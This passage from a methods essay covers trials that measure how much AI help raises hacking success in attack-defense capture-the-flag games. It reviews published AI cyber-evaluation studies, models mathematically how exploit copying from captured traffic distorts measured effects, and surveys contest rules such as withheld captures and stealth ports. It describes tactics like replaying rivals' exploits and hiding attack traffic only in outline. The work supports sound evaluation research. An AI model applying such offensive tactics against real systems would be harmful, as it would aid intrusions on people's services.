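*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a template for stating results that requires the researcher to name the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the human outcome, the comparison and the period. A result might read: "Among student teams attacking unfamiliar services for eight hours, access to the AI system, compared with no access, added 0.6 to the number of services each team broke into using exploits it discovered itself." A real report would add a confidence interval. Naming the outcome this way makes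 it easier to notice when a trial measured flags but the press release claims a gain in hacking ability.

### What published studies measured

The October 2025 study by Balassone and colleagues has the setting closest to this kind of trial, but it compared attack with defense and did not measure uplift. They ran 23 matches on a Hack The Box platform. In each match, two AI teams defended identical machines for 15 minutes. Each team had one agent to attack and another to defend, all using Claude Sonnet 4. People sometimes stepped in to redirect the agents, but there was no unassisted comparison group.

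The attacking agents gained initial access in 13 of 46 attempts (28.3 percent), while the defending agents patched at least one vulnerability in 25 of 46 (54.3 percent). Initial access meant getting a command shell, a logged-in session or the ability to run code on the opponent's machine. The comparison favors the defenders, who had full control of their own machine and could inspect its files, while the attackers started with only an address. The defenders both patched a vulnerability and kept every service fully available in only 23.9 percent of attempts.

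Other outcomes from the same matches give a different picture of the attackers' success. Only six of the 46 teams captured even the easier of the two flags on the opponent's machine, so counting flags would have put the success rate at 13 percent. Flags decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner. In the other eight, the winning team had kept its services running better.

The two teams had identical machines, so a team that received an exploit could have used it against the sender, unless the sender had already patched the flaw. The defending agents could also see incoming attacks. In one match, a defender listed the web addresses its opponent was attacking and the commands the opponent was trying to run. The software lets operators choose whether agents share context, so an attacking agent could in principle learn what its team's defending agent has seen.

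Balassone and colleagues did not block copying, measure it or discuss it. The agents' instructions prohibited denial-of-service attacks, brute-force guessing and destroying system files, but not reusing an opponent's exploit. The researchers kept detailed logs of what the agents did and used them to confirm initial access. Somebody could search the same logs for copying.

Even without the logs, the published results show that at most four of the 13 successful break-ins could have been copies of an attack that had gained access. A team can copy a successful break-in only if its opponent has made one. Both teams gained initial access in just four of the 23 matches, and at most one team in each of those could have copied the other. That leaves at least nine successes that were not such copies, or 19.6 percent of the 46 attempts. Those nine may still have drawn on the opponent's attacks, since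 an agent can also learn from a failed one. The maximum share of copies, 31 percent of successes, is far lower than the 84 percent for first exploits at DEF CON in 2014, as one would expect with a single opponent and only 15 minutes to play.

These scores are now out of date, because they describe a model from May 2025 and an early version of the agent software that had trouble opening command shells. Sperisen and colleagues give an idea of how fast AI improved afterwards. Almost none of their human participants finished the harder challenges, even with up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. By April 2026, Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands by itself, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

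Alias Robotics also produced *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), which combines five kinds of test, including attack-defense matches. Models scored about 70 percent on tests of security knowledge but succeeded in 20 to 40 percent of the multi-step adversarial scenarios. In the matches, performance varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on the combination of model and agent software.

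The range of 20 to 40 percent also comes from superseded models, and it does not separate the exploits an agent found from any that it copied. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues list monitoring among the skills that the matches emphasize, and monitoring is how human players obtain exploits to copy. A reader would want to know how much of an opponent's traffic each agent could see, and how the agent used it, before treating the range as a measure of discovery.

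Most research on people working with AI has used puzzle-style contests. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university event with 17 new challenges. They gave every participant an AI assistant and analyzed scores, survey answers and 2,299 chat messages. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this", although participants had expected to work by trial and error. When the assistant suggested a command, participants typically replied with its output about 23 seconds later.

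In that format nobody could record an opponent's attack, so Tang and colleagues had no need to log or block replay. Their method would still be useful in an attack-defense trial, because the messages would show whether a team had pasted a captured exploit into the chat and asked for a version that worked on another machine. The contest cannot be used to estimate uplift, though, because everyone in the study had the assistant. Participants who knew more about AI scored higher, but they may have differed in other ways too.

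Larger puzzle contests have a similar weakness. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event with 36 challenges. The teams with agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate, but they had signed up as AI teams rather than being assigned at random. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows a single novice who used an AI agent on old challenges, and compares the results with survey answers from 29 people who had attempted the same challenges. Following one person can show a good deal about how a beginner learns, but very little about the average effect of AI help.

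Participants can't copy opponents' exploits in a trial that uses puzzles, but it can still be unclear how they got a flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines this question for AI agents working alone. It covers 240 challenges from four collections and uses two AI models to judge records of what the agents did. Attack-defense matches deserve at least as much scrutiny, because copying an exploit from network traffic gives participants one more way to get a flag without finding the flaw.

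In a 2026 trial, Aguirre and colleagues randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI tools. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The main outcome was whether they completed three attack chains, each a sequence of steps that makes up a whole operation. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder chains with or without AI.

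AI helped novices most clearly on the first questions in each chain, which is a good reason to record intermediate steps. A trial that recorded only completed attacks could miss an improvement in finding flaws if its participants then got stuck building exploits. Half of the participants with AI access also had a model refuse a request, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge of hacking.

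Participants in this trial attacked passive targets instead of playing an attack-defense game, so they had no opponents whose exploits they could capture. None of the other studies described here randomly assigned AI help to only some human teams in an attack-defense game, so none can show how much AI help improves discovery or copying in that setting.

Sperisen and colleagues, who include several members of the team behind the trial, now want evaluations with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They note that these would cost more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Such evaluations would not have to allow replay, because defenders can make a target harder to break into without sending participants any exploits to copy.

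## How copying changes the measured effect of AI

If a trial allows replay and counts stolen flags, its result combines AI's effect on discovering exploits with its effect on copying them. Depending on who copies, the measured gain can be smaller or larger than the gain in discovery, and it can be clearly positive even when AI did not improve discovery.

Take a single service, and say that a team succeeds if it steals at least one flag from that service before the game ends. Let p be the chance that a team would make its own discovery if it never received anyone else's exploit. Let r be the chance that a team which would not have made its own discovery gets an exploit by replay. Then

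success rate = p + (1 − p)r

For example, if p = 0.2 and r = 0.6, then 20 of every 100 teams can find an exploit themselves. Of the remaining 80 teams, 48 (60 percent) copy one, which brings the success rate to 68 percent.

The formula holds even if discovery and copying aren't independent, because r describes only the teams that would not have found an exploit. If those teams also tend to be bad at reading traffic, r is lower. But the formula assumes that the prospect of copying never makes a capable team fail. A team would break that assumption if it stopped looking for flaws because it expected to capture an exploit, and then captured none.

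As defined here, p also includes teams that copied an exploit they would otherwise have found themselves. For example, a team might copy an exploit in hour two that it would have found in hour six. A record of the game would show only that the team copied it.

Now write p1 and r1 for assisted teams and p0 and r0 for unassisted teams. Subtracting one success rate from the other and rearranging gives

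observed difference = (p1 − p0)(1 − r0) + (1 − p1)(r1 − r0)

The term before the plus sign comes from discovery. AI help raises the share of teams that discover an exploit by p1 − p0, but only a fraction 1 − r0 of these extra teams adds to the difference, because the rest would have succeeded by copying without AI help. The term after the plus sign, which comes from copying, is the share of teams that find nothing even with AI help, 1 − p1, multiplied by the extra chance of copying that assisted teams have. If nobody can copy, both r0 and r1 are zero and the observed difference is p1 − p0, the gain in discovery.

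### Smaller, larger and imaginary gains

The table applies the formula to four invented trials.

| Trial | p1 | p0 | r1 | r0 | Assisted success | Unassisted success | Gain in discovery | Observed difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both groups copy equally well | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 30 points | 12 points |
| AI helps with both | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 90% | 52% | 30 points | 38 points |
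| AI helps only with copying | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 79% | 51% | 0 points | 28 points |
| AI helps discovery but hinders copying | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 65% | 76% | 30 points | −11 points |

When both groups copy equally well, the copying part is zero and the discovery part is 0.3 × 0.4. A 30-point gain in discovery shows up as 12 points because many unassisted teams copy exploits they didn't discover. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 40 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 20 percent, but about 200 in each group for the smaller difference between 80 and 68 percent. Those numbers assume that the teams' results are independent. Copying makes them dependent, so a trial could need even more teams.

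In the trial where AI helps with both finding vulnerabilities and copying exploits, copying accounts for just over half of the observed difference, 20 points out of 38. Finding vulnerabilities accounts for the other 18. In the trial where AI helps only with copying, all 28 points come from copying.

The negative result could happen if assisted teams stopped watching their traffic and left most of the work to an AI system that was good at reading code. It could also happen if the system helped search code but refused to adapt a captured attack.

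A researcher cannot tell which of these situations applies from success rates alone, because there are two observed rates and four unknowns, a discovery rate and a copying probability for each group. Rates of 80 and 68 percent fit the trial in the top row, but also fit a trial in which both groups discover exploits 20 percent of the time and copy with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.6.

How hard an exploit is to copy gives some hint of whether copying shrinks or inflates the measured effect of AI help. On the audio service that the SRLabs player describes, many teams could resend an attack unchanged, so AI help would hardly have improved their chances of copying it. On a service like that, r is high for everyone and copying mostly shrinks the measured effect. The next stage required players to understand a rival's attack before they could use it. AI help could make a large difference to copying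 there, which would inflate the measured effect. A trial that averages over several services may contain both errors.

### When copying depends on the opponents

So far r has been a fixed number, but a team can copy an exploit only after an opponent has sent it. The team's chance of copying therefore depends on how many opponents have found an exploit, which depends on how many of them have AI.

Suppose ten teams play together, five of them assisted, with p1 = 0.5 and p0 = 0.2 as before. Each team, assisted or not, has a 0.3 chance of copying the exploit of each opponent that makes its own discovery. For now, assume that no team can copy from a team that is itself using a copy.

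An assisted team has four assisted and five unassisted opponents. It copies from a given assisted opponent with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and from a given unassisted one with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The chance that it copies from none of them is 0.85⁴ × 0.94⁵, or about 0.38, so r1 is about 0.62. An unassisted team has five assisted and four unassisted opponents, so its chance of copying from none is 0.85⁵ × 0.94⁴, or about 0.35, and r0 is about 0.65. With these values, the formula gives success rates of 81 percent for assisted teams and 72 percent for unassisted teams.

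The unassisted teams have slightly more to copy, because each faces one more assisted opponent. But the difference is small mainly because all ten teams draw on the same discoveries.

If the researcher instead puts the teams into separate arenas, groups that cannot attack or copy from one another, the result is very different even though the teams' abilities are the same. In an arena of ten assisted teams, the chance that a team copies from nobody is 0.85⁹, about 0.23, and 88 percent of teams succeed. In an arena of ten unassisted teams, that chance is 0.94⁹, about 0.57, and 54 percent succeed.

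| Assisted teams out of ten | Assisted success | Unassisted success | Difference (before rounding) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 54% | – |
| 1 | 71% | 59% | 13 points |
| 5 | 81% | 72% | 9 points |
| 9 | 87% | 81% | 6 points |
| 10 | 88% | – | – |

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) provides names for the comparisons in such a table. The paper studies tests of internet software in which treated and untreated traffic compete for the same network. Spillover is the change in untreated outcomes when others receive the treatment. Here it is 18 points, because unassisted teams go from 54 to 72 percent when five of their opponents get AI. The total treatment effect is the difference in outcomes between treating everyone and treating no one, which is 34 points here.

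Neither the 9-point nor the 34-point difference equals the 30-point gain in discovery. The 34-point difference is too high because it includes copying. In the separate arenas, r1 is about 0.77 and r0 about 0.43, so by the formula about 17 points come from discovery and 17 from copying. Assisted teams are no better at copying any particular exploit, but their opponents send them more exploits to copy.

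The same problem has appeared in real data from other fields. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Vazquez-Bare, 2017) reanalyzes a trial in Bogotá that paid families when their children attended school. The program chose children at random, so some had a sibling who received the payment. In 168 households with three registered children, the payment raised a child's attendance by an estimated 16.4 percentage points if no sibling received it. But attendance also rose by an estimated 14.6 points for a child who didn't receive the payment but had one sibling who did. The overall difference between children who received the payment and those who didn't was 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance.

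Vazquez-Bare also shows that spillovers can raise the simple difference, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how strongly they affect each group. In one simulation in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026), treatment leaked to neighboring untreated units and lowered the estimated effect to about 12, when the true effect was 20.

A comparison can favor a treatment that leaves everyone worse off. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) attributes this result to a 2006 paper by Sobel, and the ten-team game can reproduce it. In one example, unassisted teams discover an exploit with probability 0.5 and copy from each discoverer with probability 0.2. The AI system makes people careless about reading code but good at reading traffic, so assisted teams discover with probability 0.1 and copy with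 probability 0.4. With five assisted teams, 75 percent of the assisted teams succeed and 70 percent of the unassisted ones. The AI system appears helpful in this comparison, but 81 percent of teams would have succeeded if nobody had used it, because assisted teams rely on copying and make few discoveries that others can copy.

### What the ten-team example assumes

The calculation treats teams' discoveries as independent, but in a real game some services are harder than others. When a flaw is very hard to find, most teams miss it and there is nothing to copy.

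It also treats every discoverer as an independent chance to copy. This may be the least realistic assumption, because a team that can't read captured traffic will fail to copy however many opponents attack it. Suppose the 0.3 instead means that 30 percent of teams can copy anything they receive and the rest nothing. With five assisted teams, success then falls to about 65 percent for assisted teams and 44 percent for unassisted. The difference is 21 points instead of 9, although the chance of copying from any single discoverer is still 30 percent.

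The example also leaves out timing. If a team first uses an exploit ten minutes before the end, its opponents have very little chance to copy it.

Onward copying raises the success rates. Suppose that each team with the exploit, whether it found or copied it, gives every other team one chance to copy it, with a 0.3 probability of success, and that the game lasts long enough for all this copying to finish. A single discovery is then usually enough for nearly every team to get the exploit. In the mixed game, 96.2 percent of assisted teams and 94.7 percent of unassisted teams end up with it, a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

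When copied exploits can be copied again, separate arenas understate the gain in discovery instead of overstating it. About 97.5 percent of teams succeed in the all-assisted arena and 84.4 percent in the all-unassisted one, a difference of 13 points, which is less than half of the real gain. Whether separate arenas overstate or understate discovery depends on how far exploits spread, which a designer is unlikely to know beforehand. The chance of 0.3 is invented, but up to 84 percent of first exploits in the 2014 DEF CON record could have been copies, so there is little reason to assume that copying stops after one step.

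### When attackers share the points

A researcher who uses the contest's score instead of counting successes has another problem, because copying can also change what a stolen flag is worth. LegitBS's *Finals 2013 Rules* (2013) set out the scoring that this group of organizers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, used at DEF CON. A team whose service lost a flag in a round lost 19 points. If N teams had stolen that flag, each received 19/N. (Confusingly, the rules call the points "flags" and the secret strings "tokens".)

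The same rule applied at DEF CON 22 in 2014, with fractions rounded down. In Yam's example, five successful attackers received 3 points each, while a sole attacker would have received 19.

The value of a flag could fall quickly, even when the exploit that captured it worked as well as before. If all the early attackers of wdub in 2014 hit the same victim in every round, hitcon would have received 19 points a round from that victim while it was the only attacker, 9 once ppp joined, and 1 once eight more teams had joined, 45 minutes after hitcon's first success.

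This rule makes the measured effect of AI depend on how many teams have it. If one team has the AI system and only that team finds an exploit, it earns 19 points from each victim in each round. If five teams have the system and all five find the exploit, each earns 3. A researcher would conclude that the system helped far less when five teams had it, even though it gave every assisted team the same discovery. Under the 2020 DEF CON rules, a team earned one attack point for an ordinary stolen flag no matter how many other teams had stolen it, so a discoverer's attack points did not fall when others copied the exploit.

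The 2013 and 2014 games were also zero-sum, so one team's gain was another's loss. Each team started the 2014 final with 2,502 points. The scores in LegitBS's *Final Scores* (2014) average 2,498, and only six of the twenty teams finished with more points than they started with. If every team had received an excellent AI system, the average would have been practically the same, so comparing average scores between an all-assisted arena and an all-unassisted one would show no effect of AI.

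Spang and colleagues produced the same pattern in a laboratory. Ten applications shared one network link, and each used either one or two connections. Applications with two connections got twice the throughput (data transferred per second) of those with one. But when all ten used two, the average throughput was the same as when all ten used one, because extra connections do not add capacity to the link.

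In a mixed arena, zero-sum scoring instead overstates the effect of assistance. If five assisted teams each take a net 100 points from five unassisted teams, the assisted average rises by 100 and the unassisted average falls by 100, so the measured difference is 200 points.

The timing of a theft also matters. Each service started with 417 points, so a team that lost 19 in every round and won none back would run out in 22 rounds, less than two hours. The Order of the Overflow, which dropped this system when it ran the contest, objected that a flag stolen early with an easy exploit could be worth more than one stolen later with a harder exploit.

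In 2014, Raon_asrt handed in 1,589 stolen flags, more than any team except ppp, but finished seventh with 2,281 points. Dragon Sector handed in 778 and finished third with 4,421 points. Sharing probably explains some of the reversal, but teams also lost points through theft and downtime, and the totals don't separate these causes. A score could also omit a real discovery. By the second day, ppp had a working exploit for the radio service, but it couldn't score there because of a programming error, for which LegitBS apologized.

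### Why a team might hold an exploit back

The calculations above assume that teams use an exploit once they have it. But attacking gives opponents something to copy, so a team may decide that the flags are not worth the risk. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of this choice.

Bao and colleagues' model has two players and runs in rounds. In each round, a player may discover a vulnerability. Once it knows of one, it can attack, keep the vulnerability secret for later, or publish a patch. A player that is attacked can reuse the exploit in the next round with probability q. If a player publishes a patch, the opponent can work out the vulnerability from it after a delay. They then compute a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

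In one example from Bao and colleagues, Player 1 has an 80 percent chance of finding the vulnerability in each round, and Player 2 has a 1 percent chance. But Player 1 gains only 2 points from a round of attacking, while Player 2 would gain 20. Player 2 also has a 90 percent chance of reusing any exploit it receives. If Player 1 attacked, it would gain 2 points and then very probably lose 20 in the next round. In equilibrium neither player attacks, and whoever finds the vulnerability publishes a patch. When the researchers set the chance of reuse to zero for both players and changed nothing else, both attacked as soon as they could.

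Copying alone was not enough to prevent attacks. When Player 2 needed twice as long to patch all its machines, Player 1 went back to attacking. In another example, with equal chances of discovery, Player 1's best plan was to publish a patch, fix its own machines and attack two rounds later, while Player 2 was still partly vulnerable.

Attack-defense games differ from the model in ways that weaken the reason to wait. The model has only two players, so a copied exploit is always used against the player that sent it. In most attack-defense games, the team that finds a vulnerability can quietly patch its own service before attacking, so opponents can use the copied exploit only against other teams. The model also assumes that the players know each other's skills and find vulnerabilities independently, and that one player's gain equals the other's loss.

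Sharing points is not obviously a reason to wait either. Suppose rivals need six rounds to copy an attack. A team gets six rounds alone whether it attacks immediately or later, but waiting leaves fewer rounds of shared points afterwards, and somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime. Waiting makes more sense if a particular rival would gain more from the exploit than its discoverer would, as Player 2 does in the example where nobody attacks.

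Real teams seem to care a great deal about being copied. In the 2020 DEF CON final, the Order of the Overflow let attackers hide their traffic from the victim if they accepted half the points, and almost every attack it saw in the first half of the contest was hidden. This is good evidence that teams will give up points to protect an exploit, but it doesn't show whether they would also delay attacks.

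In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, Shellphish's machine attacked and patched as soon as it could, and it came third. Bao and colleagues calculated that their strategy would have raised its score from 254,452 to 268,543, enough for second place and another $250,000 in prize money. However, they kept the opponents' actions fixed, and their strategy also withdrew some patches after seeing how much they reduced availability, so the calculation does not show how much of the gain, if any, would have come from holding exploits back.

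### What this does to time-to-first-flag measures

To find out whether AI makes teams faster, a researcher might record how long each team takes to steal its first flag from a service. Yam used this time to estimate how long a team needed to develop an exploit, explicitly assuming that teams attack as soon as their exploit works.

If teams hold exploits back, the measured time includes waiting as well as work. Suppose an assisted team has a working exploit after two hours but saves it until hour six, while an unassisted team finishes one after four hours and attacks at once. The assisted team finishes its exploit two hours sooner but captures its first flag two hours later. This waiting would not cancel out between the groups if assisted teams had more exploits of their own to protect. It would also leave unassisted teams with less to copy, which lowers r0 and changes the difference in success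 rates.

Copying also distorts the times by pulling them closer together. On wdub in 2014, 14 of the 20 teams stole their first flag in rounds 60 to 70, a span of 55 minutes that began half an hour after hitcon's first success. If most of them were copying, their times depended on when they got a usable recording and how quickly they acted on it. An AI system that let half of those teams find the flaw themselves by round 80 instead of round 150 would have barely changed the times, because they already had the exploit by round 70.

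The sealed reports described earlier work better when teams delay their attacks, because a team can file a report as soon as its exploit works and still choose when to attack.

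## Game rules that limit copying

Sealed reports record discoveries without changing the game. An organizer can also change the rules so that teams have less to copy. Defenders and copiers use the same traffic recordings, so withholding them to limit copying also takes them away from defenders. An organizer who shares the recordings has to make the recorded attacks useless against other targets.

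### Withholding or delaying captures

The simplest rule withholds packet captures from teams until the game is over. It can stop every grade of replay, from resending the recorded bytes to building a new attack after studying a rival's. But it works only if the organizers run the services on their own machines, because a team that controls the machine its services run on can record the traffic that arrives there.

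In 2018 the organizers of the DEF CON contest ran all the service machines themselves. According to the Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era*, teams submitted their patches for testing, and for most services the organizers severely limited which files a team could change and by how many bytes. They wanted to discourage all-purpose automatic defenses. Such limits also make it harder for a team to patch a service so that it logs its own input.

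Teams can still learn from public patches and the scoreboard. A public patch can reveal a flaw, so a trial that withholds captures should keep patches private too. The Order of the Overflow (2019) let players see most of its event data during the first two days, after a delay. If such data shows that somebody has broken a service, a team may search that service harder, although it still has to find the flaw.

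Withholding traffic makes defense much harder. Some bugs are hard to find but easy to exploit, and teams normally patch them after seeing an attack. The Order of the Overflow (2020) reports that without the traffic, each team had to find such bugs through difficult reverse engineering. In earlier years this had let one team win by a wide margin. An organizer could soften the rule by telling each team which of its services had lost a flag. The team would then know which service to inspect, but couldn't copy the attack because it hadn't seen it.

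A milder rule is to release traffic captures after a fixed delay. On wdub in 2014, 14 teams first scored within 16 rounds of hitcon. If the organizers had held every capture back for two hours, or 24 rounds, any team that still scored that early would have found the flaw without help from recorded traffic. The drawback is that a victim could have lost flags to hitcon for two hours before seeing how.

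Once the delay ends, every grade of replay is possible again. How much that matters depends on the remaining playing time and on breaks. In 2025 the game network ran only during the day, but SRLabs reports that teams could work on exploits and patches overnight. If a capture arrives just before an overnight break, a copier has all night to study it. A trial that runs in a single session avoids this problem.

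### Release after many teams have broken a service

At DEF CON in 2018, the organizers released a service's traffic captures only after several teams had exploited it significantly or play had reached a steady state. The scoreboard showed each service in green until somebody exploited it, then in yellow, and in orange once it met either condition for release. The organizers told teams to spend less time "ripping exploits off the wire" and more time hacking. They used the same rule in 2019.

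The first several teams to break a service under this rule cannot have copied the exploit from captures. Later teams can copy in any way, but often too late to gain much. The organizers said the traffic often became available only when a service was almost ready for retirement.

Releasing a service's traffic only after a set number of teams have broken it works well in a contest but causes trouble in a trial, because the release time depends on how well the teams are doing. Suppose a game lasts eight hours and the organizers release a service's traffic once four teams have broken it. In an arena where half the teams have AI help, that might happen after two hours, leaving six hours for copying. In an arena without AI help, it might take six hours, leaving two. The two arenas then differ in the amount of copying as well as in the amount of AI help.

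The rule also relies on the organizers' judgment of what counts as "significant" or "steady". The Overseers Collective's *DEF CON Capture the Flag Organizers Proposal* (2025), an unsuccessful bid to run the contest, objects to similar discretion over when services retire. If two equally skilled teams pick different services and the organizers retire one early, the team that picked it loses points through bad luck. In a trial, organizers who know which teams have the AI system could also unintentionally favor one side. Announcing the release time before the game would be safer.

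### Stealth ports

The Order of the Overflow was unhappy with its own rule of releasing traffic captures late. The delay had rewarded reverse engineering and new exploits, but it gave players much less reason to watch their own networks. In 2020 the group therefore let attackers decide what traffic their victims could see.

Each service had two ports, which are numbered entrances for network traffic. The victim could immediately read anything sent to the normal port but never saw traffic sent to the stealth port. A flag stolen through the stealth port was worth half a point instead of one. If an attacker sent a victim any traffic through a service's stealth port, that victim's flag was worth half a point for the whole round. This stopped teams from hiding the revealing part of an attack and then collecting the flag openly at full value. The Order of the Overflow (2021) kept the rule for another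 year.

The rule stops every grade of replay from captures, but only for attacks sent through the stealth port. If another team sends the same exploit through a normal port, the victim can still read and copy it.

To see when hiding pays, suppose an exploit works against a victim for L rounds if the victim can see it, and for M rounds if the victim can't. An open attack earns L points from that victim and a hidden one earns M/2. Hiding pays when

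M/2 > L, or M > 2L

If the victim would patch an exploit after six rounds of open use, hiding it throughout is worthwhile only if it then lasts more than 12 rounds.

A team can do better by switching. If it knows that the service will retire after M rounds, it can hide until L rounds are left and then attack openly. That earns

(M − L)/2 + L = (M + L)/2

With L = 6 and M = 10, an open attack earns 6 points, a hidden one earns 5, and one that switches from hidden to open after four rounds earns 8. So hiding at first can earn more points even when M is less than 2L. Teams in 2020 seem to have noticed something like this. They hid almost every attack in the first half, and after that their choices seemed to depend on whether the service would retire soon. The organizers thought that teams also considered the victim's place in the standings and how good it was at analyzing traffic.

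Another rule that year made hiding less attractive. The organizers retired a service as soon as any one team had stolen 600 flags from it. With 15 opponents, a team whose exploit worked on everyone reached that limit after 40 rounds, earning 600 points if it attacked openly and 300 if it hid every attack. Attacking openly would earn the same 300 points in 20 rounds, or about two hours, so hiding every attack could not earn the team more if its exploit would have lasted that long in the open.

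These sums count only a team's own attack points. An open attack also helps its victims, who can patch the flaw, earn defense points and use the exploit on others. In 2020 A\*0\*E beat PPP by 970 points to 968, so a contender had good reason to care about its rivals' gains. That could explain the secrecy early in the game, although the organizers also say that teams took time to develop a strategy, and many may simply have been cautious.

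A trial should probably not adopt the limit of 600 flags. One assisted team with a strong exploit could reach the limit on a service in about four hours, and slower teams would lose the chance to find the flaw themselves. The researcher would then count those teams as having failed. Even in the contest, the limit retired some services with several layers of vulnerabilities before teams had fully explored them.

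### Why hidden and open attacks are hard to compare

When a game lets teams hide some attacks, comparing hidden attacks with open ones can misstate the effect of copying, because teams choose which attacks to hide. Suppose hidden exploits last 30 rounds on average and open ones last 10. If teams mostly hide exploits for obscure flaws, those exploits might have lasted 20 rounds even if teams had not hidden them. Secrecy would then account for only half of the 20-round difference.

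A team can copy an exploit from an open attack and then send it through the stealth port, which keeps the next victim from copying it. A hidden attack is therefore not necessarily the attacker's own discovery.

AI help may also change how often teams hide their exploits. For example, an assisted team might find its own exploit and hide it, stealing 100 flags for 50 points, while an unassisted team openly uses a copied exploit to steal 60 flags for 60 points. The unassisted team would score higher, although the assisted team found an exploit and stole more flags.

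To measure the effect of hiding traffic, a researcher should choose the hidden services at random rather than let the teams choose. In a game with eight services, a lottery could pick four whose traffic stays hidden and four whose traffic victims can read, with every flag worth the same. Any difference between the two groups would then be due to the rule or to luck. Luck could matter a good deal with only eight services, so the researcher would want to repeat the lottery in several games.

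### Encrypted traffic

Encrypting traffic does not stop a team from copying exploits if it controls the machine running the service, because the service has to decrypt each request before acting on it, and the team can log the request at that point. Encryption stops copying only if the organizers run the machine and keep the keys. It then has the same effect as withholding captures, with the same drawback for defenders.

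Attackers can also disguise their own traffic, and according to SRLabs, many teams have special tools for this. However, the input that triggers a flaw must still reach the service in a form it can process, so a patient analyst can usually find that input. Disguising the stolen flag on its way out slows defenders and copiers but does not prevent any grade of replay.

### Attacks that the organizers launch

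In some games, such as the Cyber Grand Challenge, teams submit their exploits and the organizers run them. In Forensic Focus' *CGC Monitor*, a member of the competition's infrastructure team calls it a "brokered game" because competitors could not interact directly. Each machine submitted its attack as a program and named a target. For a trial, the main benefit is that the organizers get a copy of every exploit and know when it arrived.

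Competitors can still copy attacks if the victims can read the traffic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's guide to the game explains that in the final, each machine received thousands of legitimate requests mixed with rivals' attacks. The organizers expected competitors to find attacks in this traffic and turn them on their creators, according to *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), which describes how the organizers designed the scoring.

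Their formula shows how much that could cost. A machine's score for a service in each round was

availability × security × attack

The security factor was 2 if nobody broke the service and 1 if somebody did. The attack factor was 1 plus the fraction of rivals that the machine broke into. Suppose there are only two machines, both with perfect availability. If A attacks successfully and B does nothing, A scores 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 and B scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If B copies the attack and uses it against A, both score 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. Each would also have scored 2 if neither had attacked, so copying cancels A's gain.

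The Overseers Collective wanted organizers to run uploaded exploits so that every team would have the same processor, memory and network access. But its plan would also have let teams monitor packet captures in real time when they were close enough to a service on the game's map. The uploaded programs could have read those captures too, so a team could have uploaded software that looked for rivals' attacks and replayed them automatically.

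Organizers have to launch the exploits themselves and withhold the traffic to stop copying. The qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge came close to this. Competitors had 24 hours to analyze 131 programs, and for each program they could submit a repaired version and an input that crashed the original. The organizers tested the crashing inputs on other competitors' repairs, but the competitors did not play live against one another and had no incoming attacks to copy.

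Credit for an attack depended only on whether it worked on the original program. Rivals could not change it by attacking or patching, which makes it an unusually clean measure of discovery. A repair could lose points if a rival's attack got through, but always less than a third of its score. Price and colleagues kept this penalty small because a team could register fake competitors and have them submit attacks that only the real team knew how to block.

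The qualifying round had no live game, so nobody had to notice an attack, respond to it and keep a service running in the meantime. That hardly matters for a trial of discovery, but a trial of overall performance run this way would leave out much of what it was meant to measure.

### Attacks that must answer a fresh challenge

Organizers can also leave the traffic readable and require something new from each attack. DARPA, the US defense research agency, did this in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, as its *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* explains. A machine could prove that it had broken a service by crashing the service in a controlled way or reading a secret from its memory.

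For a controlled crash, the attacking program first declared which bits it could control in two of the target's registers, the small storage locations inside a processor. It had to control at least 20 bits in each, and one of the registers was the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. The contest's software then sent values for those bits, and the target had to crash with those values in place. A recorded attack contains the old values, and the chance that they match the new ones is at most one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

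This rule stops a copier from resending the recorded bytes unchanged, but not from editing them. The copier can run the recorded attack on its own copy of the program, see which values end up in the registers, and look for them in the input. If they appear there unaltered, the copier only has to replace them with the new ones. If the program transforms its input first, the copier has to work out the transformation.

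The memory attack instead required the attacker to read four consecutive bytes from a region of random data that changed every time the program started. A copier could not submit the recorded bytes because they were out of date. But the recorded input might well make another unpatched copy of the program reveal its own bytes, which the copier could submit. Changing the flag every round offers the same weak protection.

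A fresh value can stop a copied exploit from working only if it is part of the input that triggers the flaw. For example, a service could open each conversation with a random number and ignore any request that doesn't include it. Defenders lose very little, because they can still read the attack and patch the flaw, but copiers can still learn from it too.

### What a blocked replay still teaches

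Besides the bytes needed to run it, a recorded exploit shows that a flaw exists, which part of the service has it, and what sort of input reaches it. The sound file that the SRLabs player's team captured showed what input reached the flaw, and a random number in each connection would not have hidden that.

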